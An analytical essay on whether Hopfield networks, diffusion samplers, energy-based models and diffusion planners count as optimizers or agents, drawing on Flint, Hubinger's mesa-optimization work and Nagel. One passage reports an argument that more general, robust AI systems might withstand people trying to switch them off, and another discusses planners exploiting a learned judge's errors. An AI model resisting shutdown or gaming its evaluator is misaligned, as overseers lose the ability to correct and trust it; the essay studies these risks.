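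A second bell-curve example suggests why colours become extreme. Suppose a feature averages 1 in matching images and 0 in images in general, with the same spread in both. Guidance then moves the average to γ. If γ is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the average sample lies 6.5 standard deviations beyond the average matching image.

Pfrommer and colleagues studied the loss of variety in a more realistic model, in which the images for one prompt form several clusters. They found that guidance exaggerates what is distinctive about each cluster and also shifts probability towards the image the sampler would produce from zero noise. To test the second effect, they chose prompts whose unguided images split almost evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right. With 512 starting noises per prompt, the predicted type became more common as guidance increased, but the other type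 did not disappear, which their theory also predicts.

Strong guidance can also make the system less accurate. If the two network outputs had independent errors of equal size, combining them at γ = 7.5 would make the error about ten times as large, but the errors probably partly cancel because both outputs come from the same network. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a one-dimensional analysis in which small score errors push strongly guided samples far outside the target range. Changing the target more forcefully may therefore fail Flint's requirement that the system stay as robust as before.

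### Where "weak" applies

These systems are weakly robust, and in this respect they are closer to the ball than to the robot. They correct changes to their state, sometimes very large ones, but they cannot work around an obstacle, and they tolerate few changes to their code.

A prompt of a few bytes can direct a diffusion sampler to any of a huge number of targets, though only within the range that its training covered. The sampler shows that robustness and retargetability need not increase together, although Flint's examples suggest that they do, since his ball is weak in both respects and his robot is strong in both.

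Measuring convergence in bits doesn't settle whether these systems count as optimizers, because even the 1,000-unit memory scores extremely high, and so does a program that clears a block of computer memory.

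## Whether the convergence is learned optimization

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possibilities using an explicitly represented objective. They would not call a program that clears a block of memory an optimizer, however many bits of optimization power it is measured to have, because it never compares one outcome with another. Mesa-optimization also requires that training produced the optimizer.

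### The criteria one by one

The first requirement, a space of possibilities, rules out very little. A Hopfield network with N units has 2ᴺ possible states, an image sampler could in principle end at any image, and even an ordinary classifier has a space of possible outputs. But the classifier computes one output directly, while the convergent systems pass through a series of candidates, each a modified version of the last.

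Whether that series amounts to a search is less clear. None of these systems keeps a list of options or returns to an earlier one. Gradient descent doesn't either, and it is a standard example of an optimizer. A reasonable minimum is that each move depends on a comparison of alternatives. A Hopfield network meets this, because flipping unit i changes the energy by 2sᵢhᵢ, so the sign of the field hᵢ shows which of two states is lower. A gradient compares all the neighbouring directions at once. (In a physical Hopfield circuit the field is just a current, and it is hard to say why that current makes a comparison while the force on a rolling ball does not.)

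The systems differ most in whether they have an explicit objective. An energy-based model has one almost literally, because its network assigns an energy to any image and the sampler searches for images with lower energy. The main reservation is that Langevin sampling uses only the slope of the energy and often accepts moves that raise it.

Some newer models use the energy value itself. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, compute the energy before and after each step and keep the step only if the energy fell. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, run gradient descent from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest energy. These two models have the strongest claim to meet the definition.

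The 1982 Hopfield network never computes its energy. Each unit computes only its own field. The energy enters when theorists analyse the network, as in the continuous-time version that Montanari and colleagues describe. With symmetric weights, each unit's internal state xᵢ changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = −(1/(τΦ′(xᵢ))) ∂E/∂xᵢ

Here Φ converts a unit's internal state into its output, Φ′ is the slope of Φ, and τ sets the speed. The factor in brackets is positive, so each unit changes in the direction that lowers E, at its own rate, although no part of the circuit computes E.

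One could reply that the weights are an explicit representation of the objective, since they are the coefficients in the formula for E. The dense associative memory of Krotov and Hopfield makes this reply awkward to reject. Its rule computes and compares energies and the 1982 rule does not, yet the two make exactly the same choices when n = 2. A definition based on algorithms can still distinguish them, but the distinction then depends on a detail that does not affect any outcome.

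A diffusion network has the weakest claim, because it outputs a direction v(x) and there may be no function that the direction climbs most steeply. For v to be a gradient, its components must satisfy

∂vᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂vⱼ/∂xᵢ

for every pair of coordinates. The ideal denoiser satisfies this condition, but ordinary training does not enforce it. A two-dimensional field that violates it is

v = (−x − y, x − y)

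The first component changes by −1 per unit of y, and the second by +1 per unit of x. Adding up the push along one lap of a circle of radius 1 gives 2π instead of zero. If the push measured improvement in some score, a state would return to its starting point with a different score, which is impossible.

Even so, this field carries every starting state in a spiral to the origin, and it easily passes Flint's four tests. The squared distance to the origin decreases throughout, but the system doesn't follow the gradient of that quantity. Gladstone and colleagues point out that because a diffusion model predicts noise instead of energy, it cannot give the likelihood of its current candidate, even up to a constant.

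### A learned landscape and a written loop

Training shapes the energy landscape or the direction field in these systems, but programmers write the loop that follows it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar case, the Universal Planning Network, which plans by running gradient descent through a learned model. They call it a learned system that performs optimization, but note that its designers built the optimization in.

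"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests hard-coding the optimization as a possible safeguard, so that the trained part supplies only the objective. Training is then less likely to produce a hidden search, and people can train the objective directly instead of hoping that the right one emerges. An energy-based model has this design.

An energy-based model is therefore not a clear case of mesa-optimization, because training did not discover the search. It does count as learned optimization in the broader sense of optimization that a trained system carries out when it runs. The search loop is a few visible lines of code, so these models give little reason to fear a search that nobody intended. They may still pursue the wrong objective, because training produced the energy function and may have got it wrong. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a learned objective remains underdetermined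 for inputs unlike the training data. Du and colleagues found a small example of a faulty energy function in Sudoku, where their model sometimes gave an invalid board a lower energy than the correct solution, an error that a more thorough search would be more likely to expose as a wrong answer.

The loop also matters less for an energy function than for a conventional diffusion network. An energy function works with many search procedures. A programmer could replace gradient descent with random changes, keep those that lower the energy, and still reach low-energy states, though slowly. A diffusion network's output is reliable only when the noise in the image matches the noise level the network is given, so the sampler has to keep the two matched.

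The landscape and the loop are least clearly separated in Energy-Based Transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced. During training, the program runs the whole descent, measures the error of the final answer, and traces that error back through every step to adjust the weights. Training thus selects a landscape on which this particular loop ends at the right answer. Training could in principle produce the loop as well. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms, and suggest that a fully learned version of the planning network is possible.

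### Whether Stable Diffusion has a utility function

One commenter in an online discussion about AI alignment claimed that Stable Diffusion has a utility function. The commenter argued that a diffusion network models the derivative of a density over images, so it seems reasonable to call that density a utility function and each denoising step an action.

Another commenter objected that the sampler does not search for the image with the highest density. Searching for it would produce at best the single most typical picture, and at worst an adversarial example, meaning an input that exploits the network's errors. The objector said that almost anything "has a utility function" in the loose sense that people can describe it as having consistent preferences, and doubted that this description would help anyone reason about alignment. In case the claim was about guidance, the objector added that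 guidance only nudges a large dynamical system. The first commenter accepted the point about density and conceded that the original claim was wrong.

The objection is right about individual images. Suppose a model gives image A a probability of 90% and image B a probability of 10%. A maximizer would always output A, but an accurate sampler outputs B one time in ten, and adding sampling steps does not raise A's share. The high-likelihood images that Karczewski and colleagues found were blurs and cartoons, which shows how much the outputs of the two procedures can differ in practice.

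Density's second defect as a utility function is that it depends on how a file stores the picture, which should not affect a preference about pictures. Suppose the brightness of a patch is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the file stores the square of the brightness, the density is highest at 0 and the "best" patch becomes a black one, even though the samples are just as bright as before.

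A weaker version of the original claim survives. Consider every possible way q of distributing probability over images. The model's own distribution p gives the highest value of

(average of log p(x) over q) + (entropy of q)

Entropy here measures variety. In the example, always choosing A scores ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105, while sampling in proportion to p scores exactly 0. So an accurate sampler does maximize something, but it is a property of the whole population of outputs, not of any single image. Every distribution also maximizes the version of this quantity that uses its own density. This supports the objector's more general complaint, because we learn little about this process from a utility function that anyone can construct for any random process.

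### Diffusion as evolutionary search

*Diffusion Models are Evolutionary Algorithms* (Zhang, Hartl and colleagues, 2025) claims that diffusion models inherently carry out evolution, with selection, mutation and reproductive isolation. If so, a sampler would be searching for fit candidates.

The equivalence needs components that an image generator lacks. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues list a rule that converts fitness into probability density and a denoiser that works with it. Their algorithm, Diffusion Evolution, builds the denoiser from a population. It evaluates every member's fitness, then moves each member towards a weighted average of the whole population, in which fitter and closer members count for more. Random noise serves as mutation. A standard image sampler works on one image at a time and never evaluates fitness. The equations match only if one defines fitness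 as a function of the probability that the network has already learned.

*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) identifies another way the algorithm departs from diffusion. A correct denoiser weights each possible clean point by the target density alone. Diffusion Evolution averages over its current members, so crowded places count for more even if they are no fitter. Suppose two points are equally fit, but 90% of the population is at one and 10% at the other. A member halfway between them should be drawn to both equally, but the average favours the crowded point by nine to one. Correcting this would require dividing by the population's density, which is unknown. Ackermann and Peluchetti conclude that the method is better understood as a form of consensus-based optimization, in which candidates move towards fitness-weighted averages of their neighbours.

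Selection can be added to a diffusion model from outside. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, a 2025 tutorial and review, describes a refinement procedure that uses a diffusion model to produce variants of existing designs and then keeps those with high rewards. This is a search with an explicit objective, but the objective comes from the reward function, and the diffusion model mainly makes the variants plausible.

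### Solving problems by lowering an energy

A system that searches for good answers and one that relies on learned heuristics can behave alike in training but generalize very differently, like the two maze-solvers that Hubinger described on AXRP. Testing a system on harder problems than those in training can therefore help tell which kind it is. Giving it extra time can also help, since a fixed set of heuristics has no obvious way to use that time.

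Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when search at run time pays. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend on N problems that each need a different solution. A system that contributes x bits of its own on each problem costs f(x) bits to find. The total applied to each problem is

(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = x² and the total optimization power P is large enough, the best amount of run-time search, x, is N/2, so it grows with the number of task types, N. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. If programmers write the search themselves, f(x), the optimization power needed to learn it, is close to zero, and the case for using search is even stronger.

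John Hopfield and David Tank made the best-known early attempt in 1985, with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. For ten cities they used 100 units, one for each combination of a city and a position in the tour. The energy combined the tour's length with penalties for breaking the rules, such as visiting two cities at once. Sixteen of their 20 runs ended in a valid tour, and about half found one of the two shortest of the 181,440 possible tours.

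Others had trouble reproducing this. In 1988, G. V. Wilson and G. S. Pawley reported that only about 15% of their runs gave a valid tour. Such failures are unsurprising because swapping two cities in a tour means changing four units, and every state in between breaks a rule, so penalized states surround each valid tour. Hopfield and Tank used graded units that could take intermediate values, which lowers the energy barriers between tours but does not remove them.

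Extra steps do not help such a network once it has settled in a local minimum. The experiment also does not test generalization, because Hopfield and Tank calculated the weights from the distances between cities rather than training them. It does show an odd result of the explicit-objective criterion. On a strict reading, a machine built to solve optimization problems is not an optimizer if it never represents the objective separately from its own physics. Montanari and colleagues describe modern devices of this kind, including Ising machines and networks of oscillators, in which engineers build an optimization problem into the physical interactions and let the device relax towards a low-energy state.

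IRED, a model by Du and colleagues, learns its energy function from solved examples. Its network takes a problem and a proposed answer and outputs an energy. To find an answer, IRED takes several downhill steps on each of ten energy landscapes in turn, from smooth to sharp. During training, the network learns the slope of each landscape by denoising corrupted answers, and a contrastive term trains it to give wrong answers a higher energy than right ones.

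The table compares IRED with an ordinary diffusion model on problems like those in training and on harder ones.

| Task | Training problems | Harder problems | IRED: ordinary, harder | Diffusion: ordinary, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 31–42 digits given | 17–34 digits given | 99.4%, 62.1% | 66.1%, 10.3% |
| Which nodes of a graph are connected | Up to 12 nodes | Up to 18 nodes | 99.1%, 93.8% | 61.6%, 61.3% |
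| First move of a shortest path | 15 nodes | 25 nodes | 92.6%, 91.9% | 45.2%, 46.9% |

The Sudoku result is the most informative, because a recurrent network that did slightly better than IRED on the ordinary puzzles (99.8%) solved only 28.6% of the harder ones. The training puzzles and the harder puzzles overlap slightly in how many digits are given, so a few of the harder ones may be no harder than those in training.

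Du and colleagues also removed parts of the method to test what each contributed on the harder puzzles. With noisy, diffusion-style updates, the model solved 35.0%. Plain descent raised this to 45.1%, several steps per landscape to 59.7%, and contrastive training to 62.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes to the search rather than from contrastive training. Taking more steps on each landscape also helped substantially on the harder puzzles and modestly on the ordinary ones.

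The gains were smaller on other tasks. For matrix inversion, going from 10 to 40 steps cut the error on harder cases from 0.2110 to 0.2063. This is a reduction of about 2%, which Du and colleagues call substantial, but the remaining error is still more than 20 times the error on ordinary cases. More descent steps help only if the energy landscape is right for the new problem. In Sudoku, the rule against repeated digits is the same however many digits are missing, which may be why the learned energy transferred so well.

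Energy-Based Transformers apply the same idea to text. The network gives a proposed next token a lower score the better it fits the preceding text, and the program improves a random initial proposal by descending that score. Gladstone and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and found that extra computation at run time improved it by up to 29%. A standard transformer cannot use more computation on a single token, so its perplexity did not change.

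On a bracket-matching test, running more steps improved perplexity by 7.2%, and also choosing the lowest-energy candidate raised the improvement to 18.7%. These gains depended heavily on varying the step size during training. Without that variation, extra steps made predictions 1.5% worse, and extra steps with candidate selection improved them by only 0.2%.

The improvement was roughly proportional to how unfamiliar the text was. One Energy-Based Transformer also predicted three of four unfamiliar datasets better than a standard transformer that had done slightly better on the training text:

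| Text | Standard transformer | Energy-Based Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary mathematics questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Bracket matching | 131.5 | 125.3 |

This is evidence that extra steps help on unfamiliar material, but not that the model solves harder problems. The models were too small to reach high accuracy on many of these tests, so Gladstone and colleagues reported perplexity instead. They expect the method to beat standard transformers at full scale, extrapolating to models and datasets about 1,000 times larger.

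Iterated improvement does not need an explicit energy. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that repeatedly revises its own answer, and reported that a version with about five million parameters solved about 87% of a set of very difficult Sudoku puzzles. Training used puzzles of the same kind, so the score doesn't measure performance on harder ones. Still, the result weakens any argument that such systems are effective because they represent an objective explicitly.

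### When the output is a plan

An image sampler's work ends with a picture in memory. Some diffusion samplers produce a plan instead, and a robot acts on it.

In 2022, Michael Janner, Yilun Du and colleagues introduced Diffuser, a diffusion sampler that generates plans. It treats a plan as a grid in which each column lists the expected situation and the action to take at one moment. The sampler starts from a grid of noise and denoises all the columns together. To make the plan start from the present situation, the program fixes the first column at its observed values, much as inpainting fixes the known part of a photograph. It can fix the last column at a goal in the same way. A second network can predict a plan's total reward and steer the sampler towards plans with higher predicted rewards.

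With that second network, Diffuser comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than an image sampler does. Planning algorithms are among their standard examples of optimizers, and here the program works on plans and computes an estimate of how good they are. In its ideal form it samples from

p(plan) × exp(predicted reward)

so it still trades reward against plausibility and does not simply maximize reward.

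Diffusion Policy (Chi et al., 2023) uses no reward. It learns from human demonstrations which action sequences tend to follow a given camera view. In a typical set-up, it generates 16 actions, executes eight, and then generates a new sequence from a new camera view. Later robot controllers kept this pattern. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024), for example, generates blocks of 50 actions with flow matching.

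Replanning changes which system one should test against Flint's definition. Within a single run of the sampler, the state is a grid of numbers and the target set is the set of plausible plans. Once a robot acts, observes and replans, the state includes the objects on the table, and the target set can be an arrangement of those objects. If each cycle halves a block's distance from its target, a block that starts 8 centimetres away is 1 centimetre away after three cycles. If someone then pushes it back to 8 centimetres, three more cycles bring it to 1 centimetre again. Each new run starts from the block's new position, so the sampler does not have to recover from the push.

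Chi and colleagues tried this with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block onto a marked outline. When they moved the block while the robot was adjusting it, the robot changed direction and pushed from the other side. When they moved it after the robot had finished and was leaving, the robot went back and corrected the block's position before moving on. This directly demonstrates Flint's fourth test, and the target is a physical location.

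The combined system can also pass the test when its sampler alone would fail. A scheduled sampler can't correct a push that comes after its last denoising step, but a faulty plan does limited damage if the robot discards half of it and plans again. For the same reason, Du and colleagues scored their path planner only on whether its first move shortened the distance to the goal. This measure suits a controller that replans, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the rest of the plan.

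Even with replanning, Diffusion Policy has no explicit objective, because its network contains no separate score for how well the block fits the outline. The robot moves the block toward the outline because the demonstrators did, and its recovery depends on the training data covering similar positions. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the policy may be a set of learned heuristics, while under Flint's, the robot, block and table together form an optimizing system.

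### Whether diffusion planners avoid the failures of direct maximization

A second online debate concerned what happens when such planners become far more capable. One participant imagined taking a network that scores how much a picture looks like a face, and searching for the picture with the highest score. The result would not be a realistic face, because a strong search finds the inputs on which the network is wrong. The participant feared that a powerful planner would similarly find plans that a learned model of good outcomes wrongly scores highly.

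The other participant replied that diffusion planners do not work like this. They sample from

P(plan | the target is met)

and spending more computation on such a sampler makes its plans more realistic without making them more extreme. If the part that judges plans is poor, the planner will produce a realistic plan for the wrong thing. The failure would resemble a convincing picture of a skeleton when the user wanted a living person, and not a grotesque face.

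The first participant agreed that sampling avoids the problem with faces but saw other limits. A planner that imitates people can only propose what people would think of, including their mistakes. A plan to build a powerful maximizer, for example, might look ordinary and still be dangerous. Training could also favour plans that look human to the people checking them, rather than plans that humans would really make. The reply was that a planner can learn from simulated experience instead of human examples, and that developers can keep retraining the judge as the planner improves and test systems in closed simulations first.

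Both are partly right. Sampling protects against rare errors as long as good plans are common. Suppose the judge accepts every good plan and wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad ones. If 10% of the generator's plans are good, about 99% of the accepted plans are good. A maximizer lacks this protection because it chooses a bad plan whenever one has the top score.

The protection disappears when the request is unusual. If only one plan in a million is good, the same judge accepts about 1,000 bad plans for each good one. The plans may all look realistic, as the second participant predicted, but almost none would work. This is likely for ambitious goals, since few ordinary plans achieve them. Retraining the judge helps only if its error rate falls as fast as good plans become rare.

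The claim about extra computation also holds only for some uses of that computation. More denoising steps bring the sampler closer to its intended distribution, but generating many plans and keeping the one with the highest score moves back towards maximization. If one plan in 10,000 wrongly receives the top score, a batch of ten contains such a plan about 0.1% of the time, but a batch of 100,000 almost always does. Strong guidance can have a similar effect, as it already does in image generators. A diffusion planner is therefore safer than a direct maximizer only while its designers limit how strongly they select for the score.

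## Whether the definition admits too much

A robot that replans with a diffusion model behaves somewhat like an agent. A network that restores a damaged pattern does not, yet it meets Flint's definition too. This suggests an argument against the definition:

1. Any system with an attractor meets the definition, as long as the attractor is small compared with its basin.
2. Hopfield networks, energy-based models and diffusion samplers have such attractors.
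3. These systems are not what people mean by "optimizer".
4. The definition is therefore too broad.

### Does every attractor count?

Flint largely accepts that every attractor counts. He describes his concept as very close to a dynamical system with one or more attractors. When asked about AI researcher Ramana Kumar's example of a black hole in the middle of a galaxy, Flint replied that it would qualify, and so would a large planet that pulls in smaller ones.

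Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, argues that the fourth test is redundant. If every state in the basin leads to the target, a disturbance that leaves the system in the basin cannot change where the system ends up. She is right about any system whose future depends only on its current state, such as a Hopfield network. Her argument applies to a scheduled diffusion sampler only if the step number counts as part of the state. A very noisy image then belongs to the basin at the first step but not at the last. The fourth test is still useful here because it draws attention to how much the basin shrinks during a run.

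Requiring a small target excludes some attractors, but which ones depends on how an observer describes the states. For example, a metal bar that is hot at one end always evens out in temperature. Suppose 1,000 packets of energy are divided between its two halves. Splits with 450 to 550 packets in each half make up about 10% of the possible splits but more than 99.8% of the ways to assign individual packets to halves, and the contrast becomes extreme with more packets. The bar therefore meets the definition if its states are temperatures, but not if they are arrangements of energy. Flint counts arrangements when he says that a universe drifting towards maximum entropy is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

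### Do these systems have attractors?

Hopfield networks have attractors, and in long runs an energy-based model's samples keep returning to a region, though not always the intended one.

Of the three systems, an ordinary diffusion sampler least clearly fits the definition, because its update rule changes at every step and it cannot correct a late perturbation that moves the sample away from plausible images. On a strict reading, the argument does not apply to it, even though it is the best known of the three.

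That does little to defend Flint's definition. An attractor sampler that runs until the noise is gone meets the definition much more plausibly than an ordinary sampler does, yet it is no more like an agent. If the definition is too broad, an image generator that runs this way is enough to show it.

### What the word should cover

Flint intended his definition to cover more than agents. He places optimizing systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents, and treats optimization as a matter of degree. In his reply about the galaxy, he conceded that his definition is not yet a good account of agency. So if the claim is that Flint's own term was not meant to cover these systems, it is false.

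It is also doubtful as a claim about engineering, because engineers call gradient descent an optimization algorithm, and an energy-based model performs noisy gradient descent on a learned function.

The claim is more plausible for AI safety, where people want the word "optimization" to identify a source of danger. Kosoy points out that a theory of "optimization risks" based on Flint's definition would have to include pandemics, runaway global warming and vacuum collapse in a particle accelerator. These all involve movement towards a target, but they need entirely different solutions.

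The definition's breadth is therefore a problem only if someone claims that everything it admits is dangerous. One alignment researcher used Flint's definition in an argument that doesn't make that claim. In this argument, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment creates an optimizing system for that task's target, and an object is more general if it can solve more varied tasks. As AI systems become more general and robust, the disturbances they withstand might include people trying to switch them off.

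That argument doesn't apply to a memory network or an image sampler, since closing the program ends the run. It depends on a particular kind of robustness that most attractors lack. It also has its own boundary problem, because an accounting program and its human user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts. The researcher suggested requiring that the system still reach its target if the human behaves differently.

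### Accepting attractors and looking for agents

The research group Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers. In *Defining optimization*, it explains that most people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, so very simple systems with attractors are poor examples of it. Dovetail considers agents more interesting optimizers.

This reply is reasonable, since a category can be correct even if most of its members are dull. But people must then use "agent" to make the distinction they wanted to make with "optimizer". Dovetail's *Optimization*, a guide to the group's terms, describes agents as especially dangerous because they are "trying" to change things, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, but it does not define "trying".

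An optimizing system is one whose state moves up a given ordering. "Optimizer" is an intermediate term for the specific region of the system responsible for that movement. In an image generator, the memory that holds the weights and code is a fairly clear candidate. A ball in a valley has no such region, but a program that clears a block of memory does, so neither term identifies agents.

### Optimization plus learning

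Kosoy proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Flint's example of an optimizer that isn't an agent is a tree, and she objects that he names no AI system of this kind. She doubts that any exist, and thinks systems not designed as agents are dangerous because agency can arise in them anyway.

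Attractor samplers seem to be exactly what she asked for, since they are AI systems that plausibly meet Flint's definition and their weights stay fixed while they run. Du and colleagues' Sudoku solver is perhaps a better example, because it reaches useful answers by lowering a learned energy.

Kosoy's condition has to concern unknown rules, not just an unknown starting state. Otherwise a ball rolling into a valley would also be an agent, because it reaches the bottom from starting points that weren't specified in advance. An autonomous sampler infers from the image how much noise it contains, and a memory network settles on the right pattern without any input identifying which one was damaged. One could say that these systems learn something, but only about their starting state.

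Suppose, for example, that a program moves a number towards 0 by subtracting a tenth of it at each step. Starting from 1, it reaches 0.12 after 20 steps. If every subtraction instead acts as an addition and the program doesn't detect the change, the number grows to 6.7 over the same 20 steps. A system that learned would detect after a step or two that the number was moving the wrong way and reverse its steps, which none of the standard samplers does.

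The examples answer Kosoy's question literally, but they do not refute her main point, because the dangerous systems might still all be agents. Flint singled out optimizing systems because of their potential to reshape the world, and an image sampler or a Sudoku solver has very little of that potential.

### Optimizers that the definition leaves out

Other critics find the definition too narrow. A loop that repeatedly sets a number to zero passes all four tests, but a program that minimizes x² − 6x by working out the derivative symbolically, solving 2x − 6 = 0 and printing 3 does not. The program has no estimate that moves towards the answer, and if someone changes the 6 in the equation to an 8 before the program solves it, the program prints 4. It therefore fails the fourth test, although solving for the point where the derivative is zero is one of the most familiar ways to optimize.

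One reply is to call the first program a maximizer (or here a minimizer), because it finds the best value, and to reserve "optimizer" for systems that improve a state step by step. This settles what to call each kind, but real programs often mix the two. Some algorithms for finding a matrix's eigenvalues, for example, split the problem into smaller ones and solve those iteratively, and the smaller problems may have different objectives from the original. If an AI system worked this way, making its inner searches safe might not make the whole system safe.

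Diffusion models are a closer comparison, because engineers can compress a sampler into a network that takes a single step. In 2022, Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho trained a student network to do in one step what the original sampler did in two, then used the student as the next teacher. Ten rounds would reduce 1,024 steps to one. In 2023, Yang Song and colleagues introduced consistency models, which learn to jump from any point on a deterministic sampler's path straight to its end. Their one-step version reached an FID of 3.55 on CIFAR-10 (lower is better), compared with about 2 for the multi-step sampler it learned from.

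With the two-number dataset, a perfectly distilled network would output +1 for a positive starting value and −1 for a negative one, just as the full sampler does after many steps. But a single pass has no intermediate steps to disturb, so, as with the photograph autoencoder, it is not a candidate for optimization in Flint's sense. Repeating the pass with fresh noise in between, as consistency models allow, would make the process a candidate again.

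The definition thus classifies two systems differently even though they produce nearly the same images. This is a serious fault if the aim is to measure what a system can achieve, but not if the aim is to identify processes that recover from disturbance, because the one-step network has no such process.

The difference matters less for a robot. If a one-step planner produced the same plans as its multi-step teacher, a robot that replanned with it would recover from a moved block just as well, because it recovers by looking again and making a new plan. The robot, block and table would still form an optimizing system.

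### Goals with no end point

Requiring a target set also excludes goals that can always be pursued further. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster at any speed, so no set of speeds is the target. Flint acknowledges this problem and notes a similar one in his own example of a person trying to make money.

Dovetail's definition avoids this problem by requiring that the system move up an ordering of states. Kosoy also thinks it is more natural to describe agents with utility functions, which grade every state, than with a division into target and non-target states.

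The definition excludes some systems, although Flint worries that it would admit everything because one can rank a system's states in the order it visits them. The two-unit Hopfield network with opposite weights cycles through four states, so it cannot climb any ordering at every step. A rock that stays wherever someone puts it doesn't climb an ordering either. But any system that never returns to a state it has left climbs some ordering. Dovetail therefore has to specify the ordering in advance, which raises the same difficulty as specifying a target set in advance.

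### An older version of the dispute

Philosophers of biology had much the same argument in the twentieth century. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, wanted to explain goal-directed behaviour without referring to minds or to future events acting on the present. He identified two marks of such behaviour, plasticity and persistence. A plastic system can reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes, and a persistent system compensates for disturbances and continues towards the goal. These marks correspond closely to Flint's requirements of a broad basin and recovery from disturbance.

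The standard counterexample was a ball in a bowl. It rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, yet few people think it has a goal. Flint called nearly the same example weak optimization. Nagel instead added a condition to exclude it.

He required the variables involved in the correction to be independent of each other. In a body that keeps its temperature steady, heat loss and shivering are independent because either could in principle occur without the other, so it takes a mechanism to match them. In the bowl, gravity and the slope determine the force on the ball at each position, so there is no separate variable to adjust.

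This criterion is hard to apply to a Hopfield network. The field that corrects a wrong unit depends entirely on the values of the other units, just as the force on the ball depends on its position, so by that comparison the network fails. Its defenders could answer that different weights would produce a different correction in the same state, so no law of nature links the state to the correction. But reshaping the bowl would also change the force on the ball at the same position. Whether two variables are independent therefore depends on which parts of the system one treats as fixed.

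Diffusion samplers are a clearer case. The noise in the image and the size of the next step can vary independently. A scheduled sampler doesn't adjust the step to match the noise after a disturbance, so it has the independence but not the compensation. A closed-loop sampler estimates the noise and adjusts the step accordingly. It seems to meet Nagel's condition about as well as a thermostat does, so the condition still admits some image generators even though it excludes the ball.

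Daniel McShea, a biologist who revived Nagel's approach, is more willing to accept minimal cases. He treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so simple physical systems can have a little of it. In his account, a larger field surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it, as a food gradient guides a bacterium. Wherever the bacterium strays, the field still directs it back. A learned energy landscape plays a similar role because it provides a direction at every state, though it exists only as a calculation, not as a physical field outside the system.

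Flint and McShea both avoid drawing an arbitrary line, but as a result their accounts don't explain what makes animals or agents special.

### Agents and devices

Later researchers proposed tests for agency itself. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people find mechanical explanations more useful for some things, such as planets, and explanations in terms of beliefs and goals more useful for others, such as animals. They describe a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone:

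odds of agent to device = prior odds × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

They illustrated the method with the paths of an object in a small grid world.

The device and agent descriptions of the 1982 Hopfield network can be interchangeable. In the device description, each unit takes the sign of its field, and in the agent description, it takes whichever value gives the lower energy. Both use the same weights and predict the same behaviour, so observing the network cannot change the prior odds between them.

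A more ambitious agent hypothesis is that the network aims for one of its stored memories. This hypothesis might predict success in 99% of runs, allowing for occasional mistakes, while the device description predicts the 85% that Hopfield found. If 85 of 100 runs succeed, the evidence favours the device description by about a trillion to one. The network's tendency to get stuck in unwanted minima is therefore strong evidence against the idea that it competently pursues memories.

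The evidence for agency is stronger for the robot that pushes a block onto an outline. Suppose someone moves the block to five new positions, and at each one the robot can start pushing in any of eight directions. If "it wants the block on the outline" gives a probability of 90% to the direction the robot takes each time, and a device description with no information about these positions gives it one in eight, the evidence favours the agent description by (0.9/0.125)⁵, or about 19,000 to one. A longer device description could list the right response to every position, but a prior that favours short descriptions would penalize it.

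An image sampler is harder to explain by a goal, because the goal takes so long to specify. "Produce a plausible photograph" predicts little without a description of which images are plausible, and that description would be roughly as complicated as the network. Describing the sampler as an agent is therefore hardly simpler than describing the network itself.

These examples suggest that Orseau and colleagues are right to call their definition relative, since its result depends on the prior and on which goals and mechanisms an observer considers. The definition also relies only on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish Hubinger's two maze-solvers until someone moves the arrow.

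### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would have followed a different policy had its actions produced different results. The paper also derives an algorithm for finding agents in data. The test is close to Kosoy's condition, because both depend on how a system responds when its actions have different effects.

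If the change comes after training, all the standard systems fail. Suppose a fault makes every unit in the eight-unit Hopfield network take the opposite of the value it computes. Starting from pattern A, the network leaves its memory and settles with each half evenly divided between + and −, at an energy of +1, its maximum. An image sampler with reversed steps would likewise move away from plausible images. The block-pushing robot can cope with a moved block, but with reversed controls it would detect the block in the wrong place, replan and push the wrong way again.

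The results differ if the change comes before training and training counts as adaptation:

- **Hopfield network:** the Hebbian rule computes the weights from the patterns alone, so changing the effect of an update makes no difference to them.
- **Diffusion sampler:** training rewards accurate denoising and never runs the sampler, so the network would be the same even if every sampling step had the opposite effect.
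- **Energy-based model:** training compares the sampler's results with the data, so it responds to some changes. In the one-weight example with runs of pure descent, halving the step size would double the learned slope. Reversing the steps would defeat it, because the usual update would keep steepening the slope while the samples spread further out.
- **Energy-Based Transformer:** training traces the final error back through every step, so it could adapt even to a reversal.
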